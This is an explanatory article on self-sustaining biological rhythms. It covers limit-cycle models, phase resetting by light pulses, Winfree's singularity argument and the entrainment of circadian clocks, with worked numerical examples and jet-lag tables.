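# Circadian Clocks, Central Pattern Generators and Gait as Robust Biological Oscillators

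## What a self-restoring biological rhythm is

A biological oscillator is a living system, or part of one, that repeatedly goes through the same sequence of states. *Time after time* (Del Olmo, Ector and Herzel, 2026), a review of body clocks and oscillator theory, gives examples ranging from the vocal folds, which vibrate about once every 5 milliseconds, to the heart, which beats around 70 times a minute, to the body clock, which takes roughly a day. Unlike a weight swinging on a string, many such rhythms return to their usual size and shape after a disturbance that is not too large. Three examples are the circadian clock, the central pattern generator and gait.

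The circadian clock is the internal timer behind daily rhythms in sleep, body temperature and gene activity. In animals and plants its core is a delayed feedback loop in which clock genes make proteins that eventually shut those genes down, and the genes start up again once the proteins have broken down. The first evidence that the rhythm comes from inside the organism dates from the 18th century, when, as del Olmo and colleagues recount, Jean-Jacques de Mairan observed that the leaves of *Mimosa pudica* kept opening and closing daily in complete darkness. Two centuries later Jürgen Aschoff had volunteers live for weeks in bunkers with no clue to the time of day, and their daily rhythms also continued.

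A central pattern generator is a nerve circuit that produces rhythmic output without rhythmic input. Walking, swimming, breathing and chewing depend on such circuits. *Sensory Feedback and Central Neuronal Interactions in Mouse Locomotion* traces the idea to early work by the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown, and cites evidence from immobilised animals without a working forebrain and from rodent spinal cords kept alive in a dish. In both, the signals to bend and straighten a limb alternate, as do the signals for left and right, although no limb is moving. *Sensory Feedback and the Dynamic Control of Movement* attributes natural movement to constant interplay between these circuits, signals from the muscles and skin, and commands from the brain.

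Gait is the repeated pattern of limb movements by which an animal walks or runs. It involves the muscles, the skeleton and the ground as well as the nerve circuits, so more can go wrong. *The condition for dynamic stability in humans walking with feedback control* (Reimann and Bruijn, 2024) models the walking body as an upside-down pendulum, which topples unless each new step puts the foot in a suitable place. The control need not be elaborate, though. *A Simple State-Determined Model Reproduces Entrainment and Phase-Locking of Human Walking* (Ahn and Hogan, 2012) presents a highly simplified walking model whose gait is periodic and recovers from small disturbances.

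### States, cycles and basins

In all of these systems, the state is the set of values that determines what the system does next. For a clock inside a cell, the state consists of the concentrations of the clock proteins and of the RNA copies of their genes. Ji, Fouad and colleagues (2021), in *Phase response analyses support a relaxation oscillator model of locomotor rhythm generation*, described the crawling of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* by how sharply the head region bends and how fast that bend is changing. Reimann and Bruijn used the body's velocity and its position relative to the standing foot. When the state is plotted as a point, the point moves over time, and a steady rhythm traces a closed loop.

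A limit cycle, in the sense that matters in biology, is a closed loop of states that a system keeps moving around and returns to from nearby states. Mathematicians use the term slightly more broadly. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Limit cycle* defines it as any isolated closed path, meaning one with no other closed path right beside it, which includes loops that nearby states move away from.

The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which a system ends up in the same state or cycle. *Attractors*, Francis Heylighen's page on the Principia Cybernetica Web, compares it to a river basin, where rain falling anywhere drains into the same lake. Near the watershed, a tiny difference in where a drop lands determines which lake it reaches. A self-restoring rhythm therefore recovers only from disturbances that leave the system inside its basin. A walker can recover from a stumble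 that stays within the basin but falls if a harder shove pushes them out of it.

Phase is how far an oscillator is through its cycle. Amplitude is the size of the swing, or the distance from the centre of the cycle. The free-running period is the length of one cycle without outside time signals, and it is hard to measure in humans. *Mathematical Analysis of Light-sensitivity Related Challenges in Assessment of the Intrinsic Period* (Usmani, Dijk and Skeldon, 2024) compares two estimates. Sighted volunteers show a mean period of 24.15 hours when they live in dim light on artificial 20-hour or 28-hour days, which are too far from 24 hours for the clock to follow. Blind people with free-running clocks average 24.50 hours. Usmani and colleagues suspect that the dim light explains the difference. In their model, a clock runs fast in the laboratory if it is very sensitive to faint light and light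 advances it more readily than it delays it. If they are right, the standard laboratory method does not completely remove the outside signal.

### Self-sustained, damped and frictionless motion

Many systems repeat without restoring themselves. An ideal frictionless pendulum swings forever, but it has no particular size of swing to return to. If a push makes it swing wider, it keeps swinging that widely until the next push. In state space, its possible motions form nested closed loops, and a disturbance moves it from one loop to another.

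A real pendulum loses energy to friction, so its swings shrink until it hangs still, whatever position it started from. In a damped oscillation like this one, the system returns to rest. Some organisms keep daily time with damped clocks, which need the alternation of day and night to keep going.

A pendulum clock has friction too, but a wound spring replaces the lost energy at each swing. Whether the swing starts too large or too small, it settles to one particular size and continues as long as the spring has energy. This is a self-sustained oscillation, and its loop is called a limit cycle. Living rhythms get their energy from metabolism. Del Olmo and colleagues note that ATP, the cell's energy-carrying molecule, powers the making, modification and breakdown of clock proteins.

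An energy supply is not sufficient, because the system must also respond differently to large and small swings. In a linear system, where doubling the state doubles every rate of change, any closed path comes with a copy at twice the size, and at every size in between. No loop is isolated, so a linear system cannot have a limit cycle. The classic way round this is the van der Pol equation, which arose from the circuits of early radios:

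x″ + μ(x² − 1)x′ + x = 0

Here x is the displacement, each dash marks a rate of change, and μ sets the strength of the middle term. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick describe that term as friction that changes sign. It removes energy when x is above 1 or below −1, and adds energy when x is between those values. Large swings therefore shrink and small ones grow, and for every positive μ they settle into a single stable limit cycle. When μ is zero, the equation reduces to that of a frictionless pendulum.

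Self-sustained and damped oscillators are harder to tell apart in living tissue than in theory. Random molecular events can keep a damped oscillator going, so a rhythm that persists in constant darkness isn't necessarily self-sustained. *Quantification of Circadian Rhythms in Single Cells* fitted both kinds of model to recordings from individual cells and could reject neither. In more than half of the normal cells, the fitted self-sustained rhythm was so small relative to its random fluctuations that the distinction became less clear. The study cautiously concluded that the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's master clock, contains both types of cell. The case for a limit cycle is stronger for whole tissues and organisms than for single cells.

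### The simplest model

Two equations are enough to show what a limit cycle restores and what it leaves alone. Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Biophysical clocks face a trade-off between internal and external noise resistance*, used them to compare designs of biological clock:

dr/dt = (r − r³/R²)/τ

dθ/dt = ω

The amplitude r is the distance from the centre, and R is its normal value. The phase θ is the angle round the loop, and it advances at a constant speed ω. The relaxation time τ sets how fast the amplitude recovers. When r is below R, the first term in the bracket is larger than the cubed term and the amplitude grows; when r is above R, the cubed term is larger and the amplitude shrinks. The basin is the whole plane except the exact centre, where the amplitude stays at zero. *Amplitude response and singularity behavior of circadian clock to external stimuli* uses the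 same equations with different letters, and there too any state slightly off the centre spirals out to the loop.

Changing only the first equation gives frictionless or damped motion. Motion is frictionless when dr/dt = 0, so any initial amplitude persists. If dr/dt = −r/τ instead, the motion is damped and every amplitude decays. With τ = 10 hours, 9% of the initial amplitude remains after a day and under 1% after two.

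Now take the self-sustained version with R = 1, τ = 10 hours and a period of 24 hours. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from any particular clock.) The amplitude equation has an exact solution:

r² = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀² − 1)e^(−2t/τ))

where r₀ is the amplitude just after the disturbance. Suppose one disturbance leaves the swing 20% too small, another leaves it 20% too large, and each also sets the clock three hours wrong.

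| Hours after the disturbance | Amplitude error, starting 20% low | Amplitude error, starting 20% high | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 3 hours |
| 6 | 7.5% | 4.9% | 3 hours |
| 12 | 2.5% | 1.4% | 3 hours |
| 24 | 0.23% | 0.13% | 3 hours |

The amplitude error shrinks about a hundredfold within a day. Close to the loop, it falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ/2, or five hours. The timing error does not change, because the second equation advances every phase at the same speed. Two copies of the clock that start three hours apart therefore stay three hours apart.

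This is true of free-running oscillators in general, not only those with a circular loop. Their equations don't depend on the time of day, so a copy that runs three hours late satisfies them equally well, and nothing in the system identifies the delay as an error. *Mathematical frameworks for oscillatory network dynamics in neuroscience* (2015) includes this property in its definition of a limit cycle oscillator. Each independent direction of small disturbance has a rate of growth or decay, called its Floquet exponent. On a stable limit cycle, the exponent for the direction along the loop is zero, and all the others have negative real parts. In the worked example, the exponents are −0.2 per hour for amplitude and 0 for phase.

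The model oversimplifies by treating amplitude and phase as independent. *Clocks in the Wild*, which uses a close variant, treats this as a convenience, since in detailed molecular models a change that alters the amplitude usually alters the period as well. Del Olmo and colleagues call the dependence of speed on amplitude "twist" and write it as ω(r) = ω₀ + ε(1 − r), where ω₀ is the normal speed and ε is the strength of the effect. With twist, a disturbance to the amplitude can also shift the phase. If ε is a tenth of ω₀, the clock that started with its amplitude 20% low runs slightly fast while it recovers and stays about seven minutes ahead permanently.

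Twist also makes the angle on the plot an unreliable guide to phase. *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators* (2017) recommends using the "asymptotic phase" instead, which gives a state off the loop the same phase as the point on the loop whose motion it eventually matches. This definition works throughout the basin and lets one measure a lasting shift in timing after the amplitude has recovered.

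### Form recovers, timing does not

Ji and colleagues found this pattern in their worms. They engineered the worms so that light silenced their muscles, then fired 0.1-second laser pulses at the head as the worms crawled. The head went slack, reaching its slackest about 0.3 seconds after the pulse ended, and then the undulation resumed. The distance from the normal loop decayed towards zero whatever its initial size. But across 991 pulses in 337 worms, the rhythm came back early or late by an amount that depended on when in the cycle the pulse landed.

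The phase of human walking can be disturbed in the same way. Funato, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Phase-Dependent Rhythm Control of Human Walking*, briefly sped up or slowed down a treadmill under walking volunteers and measured the resulting shifts in their rhythm. A walker can also fail to recover its original position. Reimann and Bruijn started their model walker with its position off by 10 centimetres and its velocity off by 10 centimetres per second. After several steps, its velocity and its position relative to the foot had nearly returned to normal, but its position in the room stayed shifted. As with timing, the shift remains because the model's equations include the distance from body to foot but not the walker's position in the room.

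Uncorrected errors also build up. Small random events inside a cell push its clock a little forward or back. Pittayakanchit and colleagues show that in a population of clocks with no outside signal, the spread of phases grows without limit. Even a perfectly regular clock drifts if its period is not exactly 24 hours. A person with a free-running period of 24.5 hours falls half an hour further behind the sun each day, and after 24 days is awake mostly at night.

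Something outside the oscillator has to correct its timing. For the body clock, that is mainly light. For the legs, it could in principle be another oscillator in the same body, such as a nerve circuit that kept its own time through a push and drew the legs back into step. What counts as "outside" therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Real nerve circuits, however, may not keep time so steadily. According to *Contribution of Phase Resetting to Adaptive Rhythm Control in Human Walking*, recordings from cats without a working forebrain show that the walking rhythm shifts phase in response to sensory signals and disturbances, but it is unclear whether the same happens when people walk.

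A system that returns to one pattern from many starting points behaves as though it were aiming at that pattern. A pendulum clock does this too, and few people would say that it has a goal. Does a body clock or a walking animal have goals in a sense that a pendulum clock doesn't, and what would make the difference? If an AI system's behaviour settles into a repeated cycle, can the biology help predict what the system will restore after a disturbance, and what will stay wrong until something outside corrects it?

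## Phase resetting by a single pulse

Nothing inside a free-running clock corrects its timing, so one brief signal can shift its phase permanently. The size and direction of the shift depend on when the signal arrives. A phase response curve plots this dependence, with the phase at which the signal arrives on the horizontal axis and the lasting advance or delay on the vertical axis.

### Measuring the curve

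In the standard experiment, researchers keep animals in constant darkness, so that their clocks run free, and give each animal one pulse of light, at different phases for different animals. Johnson (1992), in *Phase Response Curves*, explained how to calculate the phase shift from each animal's record. In nocturnal rodents, the usual marker is the time when activity begins. A line fitted through these times before the pulse predicts when the animal would have become active without it. A second line, fitted through the later times and extended back to the day of the pulse, gives the timing of the shifted rhythm. The gap between the two lines on that day is the phase shift. Johnson's procedure leaves out the first cycles after the pulse if the rhythm is still shifting, as it often is after an advance.

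Free-running periods differ between species and individuals, so both axes are in circadian hours, each 1/24 of the organism's own period. Circadian time 0 (CT0) is the start of the day by the organism's clock, and CT12 is the start of its night.

In *Targeted modification of the Per2 clock gene alters circadian function*, researchers gave normal mice a one-hour light pulse just as they went into constant darkness, testing 12 mice at each time of night. A pulse three hours into the night delayed the rhythm by 1.65 hours on average, and a pulse nine hours into the night advanced it by 1.42 hours. A pulse between those times had almost no effect (0.08 hours). In *Circadian Disruptions in the Myshkin Mouse Model of Mania*, the mice spent 14 days in darkness before the pulse. A pulse at CT14 delayed the rhythm of normal mice by about 1.6 hours, and one at CT20 advanced it by about 0.5 hours.

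Most light response curves have a delay zone in the early night, an advance zone in the late night and a dead zone, with little or no shift, during the day. Light soon after dusk acts like a later dusk, and light shortly before dawn acts like an earlier dawn. According to Johnson, the zones fall at similar times in day-active and night-active species. Fungi have these zones too. In *Modeling Reveals a Key Mechanism for Light-Dependent Phase Shifts*, Bellman, Kim and colleagues (2018) put the dead zone of the bread mould *Neurospora crassa* at CT6 to CT12, the delays at CT12 to CT22 and the advances at CT22 to CT6.

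Light may still reach the clock during the dead zone. Johnson pointed out that it could change the clock's state considerably without causing a lasting shift, as long as the new state has the same asymptotic phase as the old one. The cause of the dead zone may well differ between *Neurospora* and mice. In *Neurospora*, as Bellman and colleagues note, light raises the activity of the clock gene *frq* by day as well as by night, so it does reach the clock's machinery. In mammals, daytime light does not affect the corresponding genes, but the clock can still shift at that time. *Discrete photoentrainment of mammalian central clock is regulated by bi-stable dynamic network* reports that artificially activating the neurons that normally respond to light in the early night delayed mice's rhythms at any circadian time. In mice, then, the block probably lies somewhere on the route by which light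 signals reach the clock genes.

### Weak and strong resetting from one picture

Take the circular limit cycle of the simplest model and set its radius to 1. At phase φ, the state is the point (cos φ, sin φ). Suppose that a pulse is too short for the clock to advance while it lasts, and that it pushes every state the same distance b to the right. The state lands on (b + cos φ, sin φ), and the new phase is the angle of that point:

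new phase = atan2(sin φ, b + cos φ)

Here atan2(y, x) is the angle of the point (x, y), measured anticlockwise from the positive horizontal axis. A full turn takes 24 hours, so 15° is one hour. *Parameterized resetting model captures dose-dependent entrainment of the mouse circadian clock* (Masuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model for mouse cells.

A pulse with b = 0.5 at φ = 90° moves the state from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1). The new point is at an angle of 63.4°, so the pulse delays the clock by 26.6°, or 1.8 hours. With b = 2, the state moves to (2, 1), at an angle of 26.6°, and the delay is 4.2 hours.

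The formula treats the angle just after the pulse as the lasting phase. This is correct only if the clock has no twist, meaning that phase advances at the same speed at every radius.

| Phase when the pulse arrives | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | no shift | no shift | no shift |
| 90° | 1.8 h delay | 3 h delay | 4.2 h delay |
| 150° | 1.6 h delay | 5 h delay | 8.4 h delay |
| 180° | no shift | no phase | 12 h shift |
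| 210° | 1.6 h advance | 5 h advance | 8.4 h advance |
| 270° | 1.8 h advance | 3 h advance | 4.2 h advance |

For any b below 1, the delays shrink to zero as φ approaches 180° and then change smoothly into advances. This is type 1, or weak, resetting. The largest shift is the angle whose sine is b, which is 2 hours for b = 0.5 and approaches 6 hours as b approaches 1. Johnson also gives 6 hours as the usual ceiling for type 1 shifts in real organisms, which matches the limit in this simple circle model.

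For any b above 1, the shifts grow until they reach 12 hours, where an advance and a delay are equivalent. This is type 0, or strong, resetting. With b = 2, the new phase is within two hours of 0°, whatever the old phase was.

Type 1 and type 0 resetting are named after the average slope of a different graph, which plots new phase against old phase. After a weak pulse, the new phase stays close to the old one and the average slope is 1. After a strong pulse, the new phase hardly depends on the old one and the average slope is 0. This graph also avoids an artefact of the phase response curve. Type 0 phase response curves often show a sudden break between large delays and large advances, and Johnson attributes many of these breaks to the convention of labelling half of all shifts as delays and the rest as advances.

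According to the model, a stronger stimulus should turn type 1 resetting into type 0, and Johnson's atlas of published curves has many examples. In the mosquito *Culex*, a 7.5-minute light pulse gives type 1 resetting and a 120-minute pulse gives type 0. In the single-celled alga *Gonyaulax*, tripling the dose of the drug anisomycin from 0.1 to 0.3 millimolar also changes the resetting from type 1 to type 0.

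Since the radius of the cycle is 1 by definition, b measures the push relative to the size of the cycle. A clock with a smaller amplitude should therefore switch to type 0 under a pulse that gives type 1 in a normal clock. This happens in mice with one mutant copy of the gene *Clock*. *Inducible and Reversible Clock Gene Expression in Brain Using the tTA System* summarises the result: a six-hour light pulse near CT17, where delays give way to advances, shifts normal mice by about 4 to 6 hours and the mutants by more than 6. In the circular model, a largest shift of 4 hours corresponds to b = 0.87, so shrinking the cycle by just over 13% would make the same pulse produce type 0 resetting.

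But greater sensitivity to light would also raise b, so the phase shifts alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Johnson thought that mutations that convert type 1 resetting into type 0 probably act through sensitivity. Koinuma, Kori and colleagues (2017), in *Transition of phase response properties and singularity in the circadian limit cycle*, lean towards amplitude, because a fixed push moves a large cycle proportionally less.

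### Winfree's argument for a singularity

When b = 1 and φ = 180°, the pulse moves the state from (−1, 0) to the centre of the circle. This point, called the singularity, has no angle, so the clock has no phase there.

A sceptic could put it down to the neatness of the circle. Arthur Winfree, a theoretical biologist, had an argument that needs neither a circle nor any equations for the clock:

1. Give pulses of one fixed strength at every phase, and follow the new phase as the old phase goes once round the cycle. The old phase ends where it began, so the new phase must do so too. In between, it has made a whole number of turns.
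2. A pulse of zero strength leaves every phase as it was, so the new phase makes one turn. Under type 1 resetting it also makes one turn.
3. Under type 0 resetting, the new phase wanders a little to either side of one value and comes back without going round. It makes no net turns.
4. Now raise the strength gradually from weak to strong. Suppose that every combination of phase and strength leads to a definite new phase, and that small changes in either one alter the new phase only slightly. The number of turns then can't jump, and a whole number that can't jump can't change at all.
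5. The number does change, from one to zero. At least one combination of phase and strength must therefore break the supposition.

Every state inside the basin of the limit cycle has an asymptotic phase, and nearby states have nearby phases. If the pulse acts smoothly on the state, the exceptional pulse must carry it out of the basin. A clock that shows both types of resetting therefore has a hole in its basin, and a pulse of the right strength at the right time can move the clock into it.

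The argument does not determine what the hole is like. It could be a single unstable point, as in the circular model, where the slightest disturbance sends the state back to the loop, or a whole region in which the rhythm dies out and does not return. The argument also does not depend on how many variables the clock has, although the number of turns may indicate how many it has. Johnson mentions a possible case of type 2 resetting, with two turns, which Winfree claimed would require at least three variables.

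### The search for the critical pulse

Experimenters can test this by applying a pulse with a strength near the transition from type 1 to type 0 resetting, at a phase near the point where delays change to advances. The pulse should either abolish the rhythm or leave it with an unpredictable phase.

Winfree reported such a pulse in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in 1970. In a review of mammalian clocks, Ueda (2007) credits this as the first report and lists later ones from single-celled organisms, fungi, plants and mammals, including the 1991 work of Jewett, Kronauer and Czeisler on humans. Human evidence is harder to compare with the single-pulse theory, because the type 0 resetting in people that Koinuma and colleagues cite followed repeated exposure to bright light and appeared only in some individuals.

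*High Amplitude Phase Resetting in Rev-Erbα/Per1 Double Mutant Mice* describes mice that lack two working clock genes and show type 0-like resetting after a light pulse of only 15 minutes. Some lost their rhythm for several days after a pulse at CT22, close to the switch from delays to advances. The paper mentions this loss of rhythm only in passing and doesn't show the records, so the evidence is only suggestive.

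Koinuma and colleagues searched more systematically. They engineered Rat-1 cells, a line of rat connective-tissue cells, to glow in time with the clock gene *Per2*. They used forskolin, a drug that turns on the related gene *Per1*, in place of light. They tried five concentrations, from 0.001 to 10 micromolar, at many phases, and made 280 recordings. The weakest dose gave small shifts, and the two strongest gave large, consistent ones with a clear break in the curve. At 0.01 micromolar, the shifts between CT12 and CT18 scattered widely.

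The team measured the scatter by calculating a certainty score for each group of five neighbouring data points. The score is 1 when all the shifts agree and 0 when they spread evenly round the cycle. It stayed close to 1 at the two highest doses. At 0.01 micromolar it reached its lowest value near CT15, where neighbouring shifts were no longer significantly related. Type 1 curves fitted the data better up to 0.01 micromolar and type 0 curves fitted better from 0.02 micromolar upwards, so the scatter appeared just where the type of resetting changed. A computer model of the clock with added noise behaved similarly, and its shifts were least certain near CT13.

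This result is less secure at low doses than at high ones. Small shifts are hard to tell from noise, and the team call their curve-fitting only a guideline to where the switch lies. The recordings also came from whole dishes of cells. Some of the dishes lost much of their amplitude at low doses, which can happen without any single cell losing its rhythm.

### Stopped cells or scattered cells

If a recording from an animal, a plant or a cell culture shows no rhythm after a pulse, the pulse may have stopped the clock in each cell, or it may have scattered the cells' phases so that their rhythms cancel out.

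Winfree came to favour scattering. After the critical pulse, he used a second pulse to probe the state of the clock. According to Ueda, the first pulse seemed to have lowered the clock's amplitude without changing its frequency. This is hard to explain with a single limit-cycle oscillator, whose amplitude should recover. Winfree proposed that the organism's clock is a "clockshop" of many oscillators, which the pulse had put out of step. He couldn't test the idea because nobody could record the rhythm of a single cell at the time.

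Ukai and colleagues did so in 2007, more than 30 years later. Ueda, whose laboratory took part, writes that the team added melanopsin, a light-sensing protein, to NIH-3T3 mouse cells, which do not normally respond to light. This let them vary the timing and strength of a stimulus much more freely than with drugs. A critical light pulse flattened the population's rhythm, and recordings from individual cells showed that they were out of phase with one another. The team also found that cells in the suprachiasmatic nucleus of rats were out of phase after critical light pulses.

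The circular model suggests that the two explanations are more compatible than they look. If a pulse with b = 1 arrives when two cells are at phases 175° and 185°, just 40 minutes apart, it moves them to opposite sides of the centre, at 87.5° and −87.5°. They are then nearly 12 hours apart, and each has only 9% of its normal amplitude. Both states spiral outwards, and with the ten-hour relaxation time used earlier they regain half their normal amplitude after about 19 hours. Landing near the singularity would therefore produce both the weak rhythms recorded immediately after the pulse and the strong but out-of-step rhythms recorded two days later.

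Small differences between cells can also be enough in more detailed simulations. *A Mathematical Model to Characterize the Role of Light Adaptation* simulated 100 cells that started close to the same state, gave them a seven-hour light pulse at CT14.6 and repeated this with 2,287 sets of parameters. The cells ended up more than five hours apart in 23% of the sets. Reducing the activity of *Sik1*, a gene involved in adapting to light, raised the figure to 42%.

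The loss of rhythm can be reversible in living plants. *Controlling Circadian Rhythms by Dark-Pulse Perturbations in Arabidopsis thaliana* reports that four two-hour dark pulses, all at the same phase, almost abolished the rhythm in about a quarter of the plants tested. When the fourth pulse came at a different phase, part of the amplitude returned. This is consistent with pulses at one phase desynchronizing the cells and a pulse at another phase partly resynchronizing them, although cells whose individual rhythms had weakened could respond in much the same way.

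Scattering has the better support in mammalian cells, mainly because Ukai and colleagues examined cells individually, but it may not explain everything. Masuda, Kon and colleagues (2023), in *Singularity response reveals entrainment properties in mammalian circadian clock*, reanalysed recordings of NIH-3T3 cells that had drifted out of phase without any critical pulse. When the population's rhythm had almost vanished, about half of the cells were still rhythmic. A flat population record therefore doesn't imply that the cells have stopped, but scattering doesn't explain the cells that were not rhythmic. For Winfree's flies, the evidence comes from whole organisms and is indirect for either explanation.

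### Reading the whole curve from scattered cells

A single stimulus is also enough to estimate a phase response curve if the cells' phases are scattered. *The singularity response reveals entrainment properties of the plant circadian clock* (Masuda, Tokuda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method in plants, and the 2023 work extended it to mammals. The conventional method needs stimuli at four or more phases. A scattered population has cells at every phase, so one stimulus samples the entire curve. The stimulus draws the cells towards a common phase, and the population's rhythm reappears.

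The phase of the new rhythm marks the stable point of the curve, where advances give way to delays. The rhythm's amplitude reflects the strength of the stimulus. In the circular model, averaging over all the old phases gives an amplitude of 0.26 for b = 0.5, 0.64 for b = 1 and 0.93 for b = 2, where an amplitude of 1 means that the cells are perfectly in step. The amplitude does not jump at b = 1, so the method avoids the awkward switch between the two types of curve.

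Masuda and colleagues tested it in 2023 on Rat-1 cells with five substances, among them forskolin, melatonin and the synthetic hormone dexamethasone. The estimated curves agreed well with conventionally measured ones, apart from a mismatch in phase for melatonin, which had the weakest effect. In mouse connective-tissue cells, four hours of warming by 2 °C and four hours of cooling by 2 °C reset the rhythm to nearly opposite phases.

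This method's success provides little evidence about whether cells stop or scatter. If every cell had stopped at the centre of its cycle, a stimulus would push them all in the same direction, and a rhythm would reappear at the same phase. Masuda and colleagues make this point and also acknowledge that the method assumes a simple shape for the curve and can't recover a dead zone. The method is therefore better suited to screening drugs on cells than to describing how whole animals respond to light.

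The 2025 work asked whether responses to some stimuli can predict responses to others. For most substances, the amplitude of the reappearing rhythm followed the Hill equation, a standard dose-response formula:

H(x) = xⁿ / (xⁿ + EC₅₀ⁿ)

Here x is the concentration, EC₅₀ is the concentration that gives half the maximum effect, and n sets the steepness. The reset phase changed linearly with the amplitude, so four fitted numbers per substance were enough to predict its phase response curve at any dose.

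The effects of combined treatments also followed simple rules. Dexamethasone and forskolin act through different signalling pathways, and Masuda and colleagues could predict their joint effect by adding their separate effects as vectors, up to a maximum. Vector addition overestimated the joint effect of dexamethasone and the natural hormone corticosterone, which act on the same receptor. Converting the dose of one into an equivalent dose of the other and adding the doses gave better predictions. Blocking an ongoing stimulus also reset the rhythm. Mifepristone, a drug that blocks the receptor for dexamethasone and corticosterone, had very little effect on cells by itself, but in cells already exposed to dexamethasone it reset the rhythm in roughly the opposite direction to dexamethasone.

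These rules held in cultured cells and lung slices, with some exceptions at high doses in other tissues. In slices of the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the response to forskolin peaked at 1 micromolar and fell at higher doses, which does not fit the Hill equation. The cells there are strongly coupled, which may be why rules for independent cells fit them less well.

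## Entrainment by the daily light cycle

A single light pulse shifts a circadian clock once, but a pulse at the same hour every day can keep the clock synchronized with the solar day, even if its free-running period is not 24 hours. In this process, called entrainment, the rhythm takes on the period of the light cycle and keeps a stable phase relation to it.

### One pulse a day

Suppose that a clock with a free-running period τ receives a short light pulse every T hours. The clock will be at the same phase at each pulse only if the shift makes up the difference between the two periods. Roenneberg and Merrow (2009), in *Type 1 and Type 0 Resetting*, express the condition as

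shift = τ − T

where advances are positive and delays are negative. With T = 24, a clock with a 22-hour period needs a delay of 2 hours a day. A clock with a 24.2-hour period needs an advance of 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

A smooth response curve usually gives the required shift at two phases, but the clock can stay locked at only one of them. Let φ be the phase at which a pulse arrives and D(φ) the shift it causes. The next pulse then arrives at

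next φ = φ + D(φ) + T − τ

If the clock is a small distance e from the locked phase, its distance at the next pulse is (1 + m)e, where m is the slope of the response curve at the locked phase. The distance shrinks only if 1 + m lies between −1 and 1, so the lock is stable when m lies between −2 and 0. The clock approaches the locked phase from one side if m is between −1 and 0, and overshoots it by less each time if m is between −2 and −1. If m is positive, a clock that is slightly ahead gets too large an advance and moves further ahead.

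On a typical light response curve, the slope is positive in the middle of the night, where delays turn into advances. It is negative in the early morning, as the advances fade out, and in the evening, as the delays begin. A clock with a period longer than 24 hours must be advanced each day, so it settles with the light pulse near its dawn, while a clock with a shorter period must be delayed and settles with the pulse near its dusk.

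If the 24.2-hour clock's response curve is a sine wave with a maximum shift of 1 hour in either direction, it gives the 0.2-hour advance the clock needs each day at two phases, where its slope is about −0.25 and +0.25 respectively. Near the first phase, an error shrinks by about a quarter each day and halves in two to three days. An error near the second phase grows by about a quarter each day, and the clock eventually settles at the first.

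Because the clock can shift by at most 1 hour per cycle in either direction, it can only follow days of 23.2 to 25.2 hours, which is its range of entrainment. The 20-hour and 28-hour days of the laboratory experiments lie far outside this range, since they would require an advance of 4.2 hours or a delay of 3.8 hours every cycle. On such a schedule the clock drifts through the light cycle, faster at some phases than at others.

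Within the range, a clock with a longer free-running period runs later relative to the sun. Compared with a 24-hour clock, the 24.2-hour clock in the example settles about 0.8 hours later and a 24.5-hour clock settles 2 hours later, so an 18-minute difference in period shifts daily timing by more than an hour. Roenneberg and Merrow explain early and late types of people this way, and add that individuals also differ in the shape of their response curves.

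Stronger light pulses correct timing errors faster. In the circular model of resetting, when the clock's period equals that of the light cycle, each pulse leaves 1/(1 + b) of a small error, where b is the size of the push relative to the clock's amplitude. A pulse with b = 0.5 leaves two-thirds of the error, and one with b = 2 leaves a third. A smaller amplitude also raises b. Roenneberg and Merrow suggest that this helps older people and animals, whose clocks have smaller amplitudes but who also see less bright light and are less sensitive to it.

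Daylight lasts much longer than a pulse. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh thought that the changes at dawn and dusk did most of the resetting, while Aschoff thought that light altered the clock's speed throughout the day. European ground squirrels can entrain without seeing dawn or dusk, so the transitions can't be essential in every species. Roenneberg and Merrow expect both effects to contribute, in proportions that vary with the organism and the season. Whatever the mixture, the shifts over the whole day must add up to τ − T.

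### Jet lag

A flight across six time zones leaves the body clock 6 hours out. As a rough model, suppose that the clock has a period of exactly 24 hours and that each day's light reduces the error by

1 hour × sin(2π × error/24)

| Days after the flight | Starting 6 hours out | Starting 11 hours out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 h | 11.0 h |
| 1 | 5.0 h | 10.7 h |
| 3 | 3.2 h | 10.0 h |
| 5 | 1.8 h | 8.9 h |
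| 7 | 1.0 h | 7.4 h |
| 10 | 0.4 h | 4.4 h |

The 6-hour error shrinks by an hour on the first day but by only about 20 minutes on the seventh, because the correction gets smaller along with the error. The 11-hour error shrinks slowly at first because light shifts the clock only weakly when the error is near 12 hours. At exactly 12 hours the correction is zero, since an advance and a delay would be equally good.

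A 24.2-hour clock would also drift 0.2 hours later every day, which speeds adjustment after a westward flight and slows it after an eastward one. If the clock starts at its usual timing relative to the light cycle and the cycle then shifts by 6 hours, the error remaining after a week is 0.9 hours for a westward flight and 1.4 hours for an eastward one. Real travellers will differ because human response curves aren't perfect sine waves and people can sleep through the light that would help them most.

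### From light to the clock's molecules

In mammals, the signal begins in the retina. A small group of the retina's output cells contain melanopsin, the light-sensing protein used in the experiments on critical light pulses. These cells respond to light directly and also pass on signals from the rods and cones. Their fibres run to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the master clock in the brain, where they release the transmitter glutamate. Glutamate lets calcium into the clock cells, and the calcium activates enzymes that add a phosphate group to a protein called CREB. CREB then turns on the clock genes *Per1* and *Per2*.

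The proteins made from these genes eventually shut the genes down, so the effect of extra protein depends on the time of night. Early in the night, when the existing protein is due to disappear, extra protein prolongs the shutdown and delays the clock. Late in the night, when most of the protein has gone, light brings forward the next round of production.

The suprachiasmatic nucleus then sets the clocks in the rest of the body. *Circadian oscillator proteins across the kingdoms of life* (Saini, Jaskolski and Davis, 2019) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed this nucleus in rats and transplanted one from a fetus. The transplant restored a daily rhythm, which was characteristic of the donor. Clocks in other tissues run 4 to 12 hours behind the master clock and take longer to entrain, so after a long flight the organs can be out of step with one another as well as with the sun.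 Flies have a less centralised clock system. Isolated pieces of a fruit fly's head, thorax and abdomen can each entrain to light without the brain.

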